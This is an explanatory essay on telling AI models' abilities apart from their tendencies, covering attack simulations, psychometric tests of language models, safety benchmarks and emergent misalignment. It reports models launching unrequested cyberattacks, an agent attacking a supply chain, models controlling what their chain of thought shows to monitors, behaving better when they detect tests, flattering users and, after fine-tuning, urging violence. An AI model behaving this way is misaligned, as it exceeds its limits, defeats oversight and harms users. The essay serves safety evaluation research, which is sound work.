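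Skill could also have lowered the number of flags. According to Campus Technology, OpenAI found that Astra had become better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If a monitor relies on that reasoning, a more skilful model may receive fewer flags for the same behaviour. OpenAI also acknowledges that its alignment results are limited by evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

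To separate the explanations, AISI could give both models the same simulation and tell them that the attack is authorised. Their success rates would then be an estimate of skill. Dividing the unrequested rate by the success rate gives an estimate of how often each model attempts an attack when nobody asks. These are three hypothetical results:

| Success when asked: Sol | Success when asked: Astra | Implied attempts: Sol | Implied attempts: Astra |
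|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 8% | 31% |
| 40% | 90% | 16% | 32% |
| 20% | 90% | 32% | 32% |

In the top row the rise is almost entirely due to inclination, and in the bottom row to skill. In the middle row, Astra makes twice as many attempts and succeeds at more than twice the rate. The calculation assumes that a model is as skilful when it acts unasked as when it follows an instruction. Evaluators could check this by reading the records of each run and counting failed attempts.

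Even a count of attempts wouldn't measure inclination perfectly. Sol might have made fewer attempts because it never noticed that an attack was possible. Evaluators could point out the possibility to both models, without recommending an attack, and see whether the difference in attempts shrinks. They could also state the limits of the task more clearly. If Astra then attempted attacks much less often, it had probably misunderstood its instructions in many of the original runs. If its rate of attempts stayed the same, it was probably disregarding limits that it understood.

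AISI has also investigated a case outside simulation, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026. In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued a supply-chain attack. The analysis's title refers to "alignment failures", which emphasises propensity. But the attack also required considerable skill, and a less capable model with the same tendency might have failed without anyone noticing.

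For someone deciding whether to release Astra without its classifiers, the 29.2 per cent figure matters whatever the cause. But the cause affects what the developer should do next. If Astra is more inclined to attack than Sol, something in its training probably made it so, and OpenAI should look for what changed. If Astra is only more skilled, then Sol was already attempting attacks just as often but failing at most of them, and evaluators who counted only completed attacks would have missed the problem in the earlier model.

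## Do language models have tendencies stable enough to be called traits?

The claim that Astra is more inclined than Sol to launch attacks is useful only if it holds outside AISI's simulation. If Sol launched attacks more often than Astra in a reworded version of the simulation, AISI would have found a difference between two sets of runs but no lasting difference between the models.

To count as a trait, a tendency should produce similar scores when a tester repeats the test later, rewords the questions or changes the situation. The scores should also predict behaviour outside the test. Someone who scores among the most cautious tenth of people on a questionnaire should usually drive and invest more cautiously than most.

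### The person–situation debate

Human personality doesn't clearly meet this standard either. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* that personality test scores poorly predict what people do on a particular occasion. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, cite his book for the claim that traits and specific behaviours rarely correlate above about 0.2. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, cite a later work of his for a figure of about 0.3. Even at 0.3, traits account for only 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

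Seymour Epstein and other psychologists replied that one occasion is a poor measure of a trait, much as one sum is a poor measure of arithmetic. Suppose the amount people talk on one day has a correlation of r = 0.2 with the amount they talk on another. If a researcher averages over k days and compares this with the average over k other days, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a correlation of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

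With k = 20, this is 0.83. A trait can therefore predict almost nothing about next Tuesday and a great deal about next month.

William Fleeson went further in 2001 and described a trait as a whole distribution of momentary states. An extravert is sometimes quiet, but less often than an introvert. According to *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), Fleeson found that behaviour often varies more within one person than between people, and stable differences between people typically account for 20 to 40 per cent of the variation. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) expresses a similar idea as

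Y = τ + s(X) + ε

Here Y is the behaviour, τ is its stable level, s(X) is the response to the situation X, and ε is noise. Averaging Y over many situations mostly removes the noise and evens out the effects of particular situations, which leaves an estimate of τ.

A language model can have traits even if its behaviour changes with the prompt, just as people have traits even though their behaviour changes with who they are with. A tester has to find out whether models differ on average and whether the differences last.

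### Personality questionnaires for language models

Most early researchers gave models questionnaires written for humans. *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić, 2023) tested seven models at two points in time and found only limited stability. A 2024 study by Romero and others, cited in Romero and colleagues' paper on the 28-propensity battery, suggested that the personalities of models that predate reasoning models might also change with the questionnaire and the language.

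Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) studied 18 models much more thoroughly in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They used two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 statements and one with 44. Each prompt began with a short biography, for example of an animal shelter worker who likes mushroom ravioli. They combined 50 biographies with various instructions and answer scales to get 1,250 sets of answers from each model.

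They then checked whether answers about the same trait agreed, and whether the two questionnaires gave similar scores for that trait. Scores for matching traits also had to correlate more strongly than scores for different traits, by at least 0.40 on average. They also compared the scores with 11 other psychological tests. The larger models, and those trained further to follow instructions, produced more reliable and valid scores.

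But each model answered as 1,250 differently described people. If the shelter worker is agreeable on both questionnaires, this shows that the model can play a character consistently, not that it has a character of its own. The 11 other tests were questionnaires too, so they don't show how a model behaves. The researchers did find that a personality set by the prompt also appeared in social media posts the model wrote, but the model could have been playing a character there too. Serapio-García himself says in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, that models can reliably change how they "mimic personality depending on the user".

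Later studies disagree about stability. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that scores varied a lot when researchers repeated the test, whereas *PTCBENCH* (2026) found very little variation. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that rewording the prompt changed GPT-5.4's scores relatively little but changed other models' scores more, sometimes more in one language than in another.

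Training may explain part of the difference. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared six models with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions. The further training reduced the variation in Big Five scores by 40 per cent. But the steadier scores could simply reflect a more consistent way of answering questionnaires. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) uses "personality" only for patterns in a model's answers, without claiming that the model has lasting traits.

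### Self-description and conduct

Han and colleagues also compared the self-descriptions of 12 models with their behaviour in tasks from psychology. One task is a card game in which each extra card can win or lose points, so turning over many cards is risky. In another, the model answers a moral dilemma and then sees it again with a user's contrary opinion. Switching to the user's side counts as sycophancy.

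Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the direction that psychologists expect in people, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Instructing models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness, but the effect on sycophancy was weak and inconsistent.

The Big Five describe humans and may not capture how language models differ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) therefore introduces 300 items about language models' habits, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five factors, all with an internal consistency of at least 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

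Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them. Their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the models' self-descriptions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The human ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with those of AI judges, so the models' behaviour did differ visibly. Changing the format from direct statements to short scenarios about the same habits also produced an unrelated ranking of the models.

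Another possible explanation is that broad traits predict specific actions poorly even in people. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this with statements about specific intentions, such as intending to turn over cards carefully in a card game. When 11 models answered these statements and did the task in the same conversation, their answers correlated with their behaviour at an average of 0.40 across three tasks, which is within the usual range for human intentions. The most predictive Big Five traits had correlations of only 0.06 or 0.07 with behaviour on the same tasks.

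But a model doing the task in the same conversation can read its earlier answers. When the researchers used separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while the correlation for a test of honesty about confidence fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Across all the tasks, only two of the 11 models still had a clearly positive correlation.

The researchers calculated these correlations within each model, across small changes to settings such as the randomness of its output. A model that gave in to users 60 per cent of the time under every setting would therefore have a very stable tendency but a correlation close to zero, because its scores would differ only by noise. So the result for sycophancy doesn't prove that sycophancy is unstable. However, in three models, sycophancy in the shared conversation had a correlation of about −0.9 or lower with sycophancy in a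 separate one. Noise can't easily explain this, so the questionnaire probably changed how those models behaved.

Models also describe their own habits poorly when researchers ask about them directly. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models multiple-choice questions about 23 habits, such as what they do when they can't satisfy all of a user's constraints. Their answers matched their most common behaviour 50.9 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for random guessing. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their behaviour from a description of a situation. The correlation between their predictions and their actual behaviour ranged from 0.04 to 0.22, depending on the form of the question. They also understated their harmful behaviour, especially on PropensityBench. Most of the understatement disappeared when the question was about a generic subject instead of the model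 itself.

Together, these studies are good evidence that questionnaires measure a model's tendencies poorly, but much weaker evidence that the model has none. A man with a bad temper may sincerely describe himself as calm, while his colleagues could still predict that he'll shout.

### Traits in recorded behaviour

Zhao and colleagues looked for traits in behaviour alone. They collected 345,667 records of AI agents at work and analysed 27,803 of them, covering 80 models and 12 kinds of task. The agents ran in 50 harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and feed results back to it. A language model labelled each step by type, such as planning or analysing, and a word-counting program measured the agents' language. Together these produced 318 features, such as how often an agent returns to planning and how often it writes "please".

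The researchers estimated the average effects of the task and harness and subtracted them. They then applied three filters:

| Requirement | Threshold | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of a model's runs on a task give similar averages | Reliability of at least 0.7 | 179 |
| Models keep similar positions from task to task | Average correlation of at least 0.3 | 118 |
| Models differ from one another | At least 10 per cent of the variation lies between models | 79 |

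The 79 remaining features formed six factors. On one of them, planfulness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 scored highest and GPT-5.1 was among the lowest. The average absolute correlation between the factors and the models' own Big Five scores was only 0.11.

This is the best evidence here that language models have traits, but the thresholds are fairly lenient. A correlation of 0.3 between tasks is no higher than the correlations that led Mischel to doubt human traits, and Zhao and colleagues had already averaged over many runs of each task, which tends to raise correlations. Most of the surviving features describe writing style. For example, the "responsible" factor reflects words such as "we", "please" and "thanks", not a sense of duty. None of the six factors measures honesty or willingness to exceed instructions, so a safety evaluator can't assume that those tendencies are equally stable.

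Other studies suggest that stability depends on how much the situation changes. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) built behavioural profiles of nine models in several registers (styles of language suited to different settings). Profiles from two halves of the test in the same register had a correlation of 0.93. Between registers, the average correlation fell to 0.76, ranging from 0.37 to 0.97.

A tendency can also be stable without distinguishing one model from another. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, gave 25 models everyday dilemmas and told them to recommend one course of action. Even on dilemmas that divided people evenly, a model usually gave the same recommendation in more than 90 per cent of repeated attempts. Ten models from different families also agreed with one another at least 83 per cent of the time. A psychologist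 studying individual differences might not call this shared tendency a trait, but it matters to users, who would probably get the same advice if they switched to another model.

### What carries the trait?

A person's personality stays with her when she changes jobs, but a language model's tendency could come from its trained weights (the model's parameters), its system prompt, or the whole product, including its tools and memory. Zhao and colleagues found differences between models after adjusting for the harness, which suggests that some tendencies come from the weights.

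But a prompt can easily outweigh those differences. In *Stable Personas* (2026), researchers told models to play people with different levels of ADHD symptoms. The choice of model explained only 0.3 per cent of the variation in self-reports and 2.6 per cent of the variation in observers' ratings. The software around a model can also matter. *PTCBENCH* tested systems in different imaginary locations. Scores for models used alone changed only within limits, but the conscientiousness score for AutoGen, a framework for building AI agents, fell by nearly 20 points in several locations.

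A tendency can drift during a conversation even when the weights and prompt are fixed. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) found that models playing patients gave nearly the same questionnaire scores in each new conversation. But after nine exchanges on neutral subjects, the symptom scores of four of the five models had risen, a change that tests run only in new conversations would have missed.

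Suppose model H asks before deleting a file 60 per cent of the time when its system prompt describes a bank, and 20 per cent of the time when it describes a games company. If model J asks 80 and 40 per cent of the time, J is more careful under both prompts, and it is reasonable to attribute the difference to the models. If J instead asks 30 and 50 per cent of the time, H is more careful under the bank prompt and J under the games prompt. Both then average 40 per cent, so which model is more careful depends on the prompt.

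The same reasoning applies to a tendency that follows instructions closely, as colour preference did in experiments by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues. If a model prefers red or blue whenever its prompt tells it to, the preference is a property of the model and the prompt together. The weights may still explain which colour the model prefers without such a prompt, and how readily that preference changes.

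Abilities, like tendencies, depend on prompts and tools. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports that giving a model a personality through its prompt changes its results on capability tests. Evaluators should therefore state the test conditions for both abilities and tendencies.

But the conditions have different purposes. One favourable prompt is enough to show that a model can solve equations, whereas H's usual level of care depends on all the situations it will meet and how common each is.

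### When a model recognises the test

Even a representative list of situations won't help if the model can tell it is being tested. A model may behave better when a prompt looks artificial, just as Cronbach's employee may be polite whenever an assessor is in the room. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate at which a model voiced awareness of being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an OpenAI training run.

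Suppose a model exceeds its instructions in 10 per cent of the cases it takes for real use, and in 1 per cent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 2 per cent of the tests, an evaluator will measure a rate of 9.8 per cent. If it recognises 20.6 per cent, the measured rate falls to 8.1 per cent, and if it recognises 90 per cent, to 1.9 per cent. The rate in real use stays at 10 per cent. A developer comparing two versions of the model could mistake better recognition of tests for better behaviour.

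Repeating the test with different wording and situations doesn't solve the problem, because a model that recognises nearly every test may behave well each time. Its good behaviour would look like a very stable trait but wouldn't predict what it does in real use.

Evaluators could discard every run in which the model's reasoning mentions a test, but a model might recognise a test without writing this down. They could also study records of ordinary use, if users agreed. The records that Zhao and colleagues analysed come from public benchmarks rather than ordinary use. Nobody was testing the agents' personality, but some agents may still have recognised that they were in a test.

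A model's recognising that it is being tested is less of a problem when evaluators measure an ability than a tendency, because knowing about the test doesn't help the model solve an equation it couldn't otherwise solve. The exception is a model that recognises the test and fails on purpose.

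## Do abilities and tendencies vary independently across models?

When a model recognises a test and fails on purpose, one of its tendencies lowers its ability score. In most other cases, abilities and tendencies might be largely unrelated, and researchers sometimes call them independent. They could mean that the two are uncorrelated, so a buyer can't infer how careful a model is from how skilful it is. They could also mean that a developer can change one without changing the other, or that each helps to predict what a model will do even when the other is known.

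These claims can come apart. Suppose three hypothetical models solve maths problems and also manage users' files. A developer then retrains a copy of each model to be more careful:

| Model | Problems solved | Asks before deleting a file | Problems solved by the copy | Copy asks before deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 40% | 20% | 40% | 90% |
| L | 60% | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| M | 80% | 80% | 80% | 90% |

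Skill and care are perfectly correlated across the three original models, yet the developer made all three more careful without affecting their skill at maths. Conversely, skill and care could be uncorrelated across a hundred models even if every known way of making a model more careful also made it give up on hard problems.

A third claim is that abilities and propensities both help to predict behaviour. Skill and care, for example, could both help to predict whether a model will lose a user's files, whatever the correlation between them. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues improved their predictions slightly by adding propensities, which supports this claim but leaves the other two open. All three claims are about actual systems, so they differ from the claim that an unusual combination of ability and goal could exist in principle.

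### Personality and intelligence in people

Psychologists have measured quite precisely how personality and intelligence correlate in people. *Personality and intelligence* (2022), a meta-analysis covering 162,636 people, found that openness (0.20) and neuroticism (−0.09) had the strongest correlations with intelligence. Those for the other three Big Five traits were even weaker. A correlation of 0.20 is small. If openness and intelligence both follow a bell curve, someone with above-average openness has about a 56 per cent chance of having above-average intelligence.

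A broad Big Five trait can seem almost unrelated to intelligence even though some of the narrower traits within it are related. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, give a correlation of −0.08 between neuroticism and general mental ability, from samples with 403,087 people in total. For depression, which is one part of neuroticism, the correlation is −0.18. In the 2022 meta-analysis, narrow traits explained more than twice as much of the variation in intelligence as the broad ones. Sociability and orderliness correlated negatively with it.

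The correlations also vary from one group of people to another, which a single average for personality and intelligence would hide. Stanek and Ones put the average correlation between anxiety and intelligence at −0.07, but estimate that the true figure lies between −0.31 and 0.17 in the middle 80 per cent of settings.

The human traits closest to what worries AI safety evaluators are probably the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, found no meaningful relationship between intelligence and any of the three, apart from a small negative correlation for one component of psychopathy. More intelligent people therefore seem to be about as manipulative, on average, as everyone else. This is weak evidence about language models, which don't share our evolution or upbringing.

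### Emotional intelligence

Emotional intelligence shows how much these correlations depend on the test. Some psychologists measure it as an ability, for example by showing people a photograph of a face and asking what the person feels. Others use a questionnaire with statements such as "I usually know how my friends are feeling". Scores on the two kinds of test correlate only weakly.

Cronbach's distinction makes this less surprising. The photographs test maximum performance, while people describe what they are usually like in the questionnaire. A woman who can read faces very well may rarely try to.

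Whether emotional intelligence correlates with general intelligence depends on which test is used. Ability tests of emotional intelligence tend to correlate with other ability tests, while questionnaires about it have more in common with personality questionnaires. People comparing language model benchmarks can easily make two mistakes that psychologists have named. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two tests measure the same thing because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that two tests measure different things because their names differ.

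### What do benchmark scores have in common?

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks, looking for a few underlying factors that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. They found three, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and core language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Together these explained 82 per cent of the variation in scores. The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models, but a second method that works better with small samples gave much the same three factors.

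None of the three factors was a tendency. Even the two tests that might have been expected to reveal one, TruthfulQA (which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions) and BBQ (which checks for social bias), correlated almost perfectly with the reasoning factor, which also covered school mathematics. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a model has to reason about the questions in these two tests to avoid a tempting wrong answer.

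Language models may still have tendencies that are separate from their abilities. Nearly all the tasks had correct answers, and factor analysis can't find a property that the tests don't measure. Klehe and Latham found separate factors for ability and motivation partly because they interviewed students about their motivation.

A newer and larger analysis has the same limit. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. All ten were standard measures of ability, so we can learn a good deal from the result about how abilities vary together, but nothing about caution or honesty.

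### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues looked directly at the link between capability and safety scores in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 benchmarks. The score was the first principal component, the weighted combination that captures as much of the difference between models as one number can (71 per cent in this case). They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A higher safety score always means safer behaviour:

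| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Using the facts given instead of a stereotype | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling a gap with a stereotype | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Doing little harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
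| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, two ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68. By that standard, ETHICS tests capability on moral questions, and a company could raise its model's score on it just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such a gain as progress on safety.

They suggest that tests of moral knowledge correlate with capability while tests of propensity don't, though they warn against trusting this distinction without measurement. BBQ supports both points. For example, a question might mention a young man and an old man booking a taxi with a phone, and ask who found it difficult. If the text states that it was the young man, the model only has to read carefully. If the text leaves this out, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model with a stereotype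 about old people may guess. The two halves of the benchmark correlate with capability in opposite directions, which an overall BBQ score would hide.

The bottom of the table also shows that "separate from capability" can mean either that greater capability doesn't improve a score or that the two are unrelated. Ren and colleagues use the first meaning and count any correlation below 0.40 as low, because a developer can't improve such a score merely by making the model more capable. Sycophancy's correlation of −0.67 counts as low by this rule, but it is about as far from zero as the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. The more capable models tended to flatter their users more, so sycophancy was far from independent of capability in these models.

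The way a test is scored can decide the result as well. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and one common measure of it, the Brier score, splits into two parts:

Brier score = E[(p − c)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. Lower scores are better. A model that states 60 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, so the left-hand part is 0, but the right-hand part is 0.24. A second model states 85 per cent confidence and is right 95 per cent of the time. Its underconfidence adds 0.01, but the right-hand part is only about 0.05. Its total of about 0.06 is much better than the first model's 0.24 because it gets more answers right.

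Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 across language models between accuracy and performance on the Brier score. For the score's calibration component alone, the correlation was 0.20. A researcher could therefore use the same set of answers to report either that overconfidence disappears as models improve or that it hardly changes, depending on the measure.

### Why correlations across models are hard to read

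The 26 models were all from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may be out of date. But even a correlation from this year's models would be hard to interpret.

There are too few independent models to estimate these correlations precisely. Of the 29 models that Burnell and colleagues analysed, 17 came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere, and many were different sizes or versions of one design. If Ren and colleagues' 26 models were independent, the correlation of −0.67 for sycophancy would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.84 to −0.38. If they contained only as much information as eight independent models, the interval would run from about −0.93 to 0.07, and the true correlation could be zero.

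Models from different companies aren't independent, because their developers train them on many of the same web pages and sometimes on one another's outputs. This shared training can make their tendencies alike. In the experiment by Taubenfeld and colleagues, ten models from different families mostly gave the same advice about everyday dilemmas. If every model is equally cautious, caution can't correlate with anything, and a researcher may mistake the lack of correlation for independence.

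Model size can make an ability and a tendency correlate even when neither affects the other. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, vocabulary correlates with shoe size because both increase with age. Similarly, if larger models are more skilled and, for a separate reason, more sycophantic, skill and sycophancy will correlate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that researchers are wrong to treat the factor behind many benchmark scores as a capability, because part of that factor is just model size.

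The usual remedy is a partial correlation, which estimates the correlation between ability (A) and tendency (T) among models of equal size (S):

r<sub>AT·S</sub> = (r<sub>AT</sub> − r<sub>AS</sub> · r<sub>TS</sub>) / √((1 − r<sub>AS</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>TS</sub>²))

If ability correlates with size at 0.8, caution correlates with size at 0.75, and ability and caution correlate with each other at 0.6, then the partial correlation between ability and caution, controlling for size, is exactly zero, and size would explain their whole relationship.

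This method works badly when ability and size are very strongly correlated. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.965 between capability and training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) among base models, which have not been trained as assistants. Suppose some tendency has a correlation of 0.7 with compute. Its partial correlation with capability, controlling for compute, would be −0.40 if its measured correlation with capability were 0.60, and +0.40 if the measured correlation were 0.75. With a few dozen models, chance could easily account for the difference between 0.60 and 0.75.

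A correlation between ability and good conduct can also reflect developers' choices. A company will probably put more effort into the conduct of its largest model than into that of a small model few people use. Good conduct would then rise with ability, as it does for models K, L and M, even if ability did nothing to improve conduct. If companies stopped making that effort, the correlation could vanish within a year.

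Finally, a model needs some skill before certain tendencies can show. To flatter a user, it has to work out what the user wants to hear. A model that can't do this will agree with the user about half the time on a question with two answers, and a tester will record no sycophancy. Completing an attack in AISI's simulation also took both skill and inclination. Such a tendency may be unrelated to ability among weak models but strongly related to it among better ones, and a single correlation can't describe that pattern. A low score from a weak model also gives very little evidence of how a stronger version would behave.

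### Changing a tendency by fine-tuning

Researchers can copy a language model, retrain the copy and compare the two, which they cannot do with a person. This makes it much easier to find out in models than in people whether a tendency can change while abilities stay the same.

The best-known experiments of this kind are about emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves and recommended violence as a way to make money quickly. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that it gave harmful answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions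 that Betley and colleagues had picked out as interesting, and 6 per cent of the time on the 48 they had chosen in advance.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but the request presented it as educational. The educational version is the more useful control because the model still practised writing insecure code, so that skill can't be what changed its behaviour elsewhere. The apparent purpose of the code seems to have made the difference.

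OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect and found that it didn't depend on code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. After training on the bad car maintenance advice, the model suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make quick money. Training on good advice about the same subjects had no such effect.

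Wang and colleagues also found directions in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while running) that correspond to characters such as a "toxic persona". Adding such a direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same with four open-weight models and reached misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. Steering like this doesn't change the model's parameters, so everything the model learned in training is still there. But it can make a model less coherent, so Wang and colleagues limited its strength to keep incoherent answers below 10 per cent.

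### Did the models' abilities stay the same?

A fine-tuned model might give bad answers because training damaged it. Domingues and colleagues tried to rule this out with a benchmark that measures capability, coherence and refusals alongside eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. They also ignored incoherent answers when they calculated how often a model misbehaved, so that nonsense would not count as misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. Misalignment barely rose in these models, so fine-tuning alone did not cause it. These checks make general damage a less likely explanation, though a model can lose some ability and still write coherently.

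A lower score may not mean a lost ability. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues' misaligned models scored 47.4 per cent on TruthfulQA, less than the original model. But after researchers trained a misaligned GPT-4o on another 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, its accuracy was no longer meaningfully below the original's. Those conversations are unlikely to have retaught it the facts about hundreds of popular misconceptions, so it probably still had that knowledge and had become more likely to say false things.

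TruthfulQA scores vary with capability when researchers compare different models, but with conduct when they fine-tune a single model. These results are compatible because the score depends on both knowledge and honesty, and reflects whichever differs more in the comparison.

Honesty and harmlessness can also diverge. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model whose rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Its score on MASK, which tries to isolate honesty by testing whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure, fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. One way of steering the model towards honesty then raised the score to 79.4 per cent, well above its original level, but 24.2 per cent of the model's answers were still misaligned.

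Language models can normally play many characters and keep them distinct, but this ability may be harder to separate from conduct. Harmful fine-tuning may weaken it as well as making the model's usual character worse. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve the different answers it originally gave in different roles. If the model still became harmful, its conduct would have changed without the loss of this ability.

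There is less evidence on whether training can change an ability without changing tendencies. The control models trained on secure code or good advice mostly stayed well behaved, but they may not have learned much from this training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout fine-tuning and found that, in one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93 per cent of its skill at writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. This looks like a new skill without a new tendency, although a model of that size could probably already write insecure code if asked, so part of what it learned was the habit of doing so unasked. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a finding that even harmless fine-tuning makes some models more likely to give harmful responses.

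### How robust is the effect, and does it grow with size?

Later experiments have also found emergent misalignment, but their results differ on how easily it occurs. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27 to 35 per cent of prompts on other subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect with GPT-4o and insecure code, but when they trained 12 open-weight models twice each, only two became misaligned both times.

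Reversing the misalignment may be harder than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues removed it with about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports an almost immediate recovery, but traces most of that recovery to a difference in length between the good and bad responses. *Conditional misalignment* adds that the GPT-4o model with 10,000 extra examples seemed cured on the standard questions, with only 0.1 per cent misaligned answers, yet still misbehaved more than the original when its prompt resembled the coding data.

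The two open-weight models that Schreiber and Goldstein consistently misaligned each have more than 200 billion parameters. Across 13 models, the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67. An earlier study of models with up to 32 billion parameters found the opposite trend, but its result was not statistically significant. The 0.67 correlation is subject to all the doubts about correlations across models, since it comes from so few models and only a handful of developers.

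If the result holds up, it also differs from Ren and colleagues' result for sycophancy. Schreiber and Goldstein's larger models changed more in response to the same training, though they weren't worse behaved to begin with. One possible reason is that a model has to recognise unannounced security flaws as the work of a careless or malicious programmer before it can generalise from them, and small models may not make the connection. A developer who tested a fine-tuning dataset on a small model and saw no harm would then have little reason to expect the same from a large one.

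## Does the orthogonality thesis draw the same line?

The orthogonality thesis concerns the ultimate goals of all possible agents rather than their usual behaviour. It therefore makes a different claim from the finding that fine-tuning can change the behaviour of particular models while leaving most of their skills intact.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". The orthogonality thesis is that nearly every combination of the two is possible. For example, an agent far more intelligent than any human could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

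Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means–ends reasoning (working out how to get what one wants). This leaves out much of what people call being reasonable. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be an excellent planner.

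### The arguments for the thesis

Bostrom's basic argument is that a search for good plans can serve any goal. A route planner that finds the fastest way to a hospital can also find the fastest way to a casino. Similarly, chess program C searches positions as deeply as A does, although C's goal is to lose.

If David Hume was right that a belief can't motivate anyone without a desire, an agent intelligent enough to discover that counting sand is a waste of time could still carry on counting. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs do motivate on their own, a strong enough desire could override them, or an agent could be highly intelligent without ever acquiring them. An agent's design might also be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

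In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) sets aside the debates about Hume and asks what someone who denies the thesis has to believe. They must think that, for some goal G, no efficient algorithm could pursue G in the real world, and that a human society would fail to design one even with a million years and huge resources. Armstrong finds this hard to accept. He starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives but needs impossible amounts of computation. If an agent like AIXI had goal G, it could design a smaller agent to pursue G in our world. If that design could succeed, the smaller agent could exist even though the agent that designed it needs too much computation to be built.

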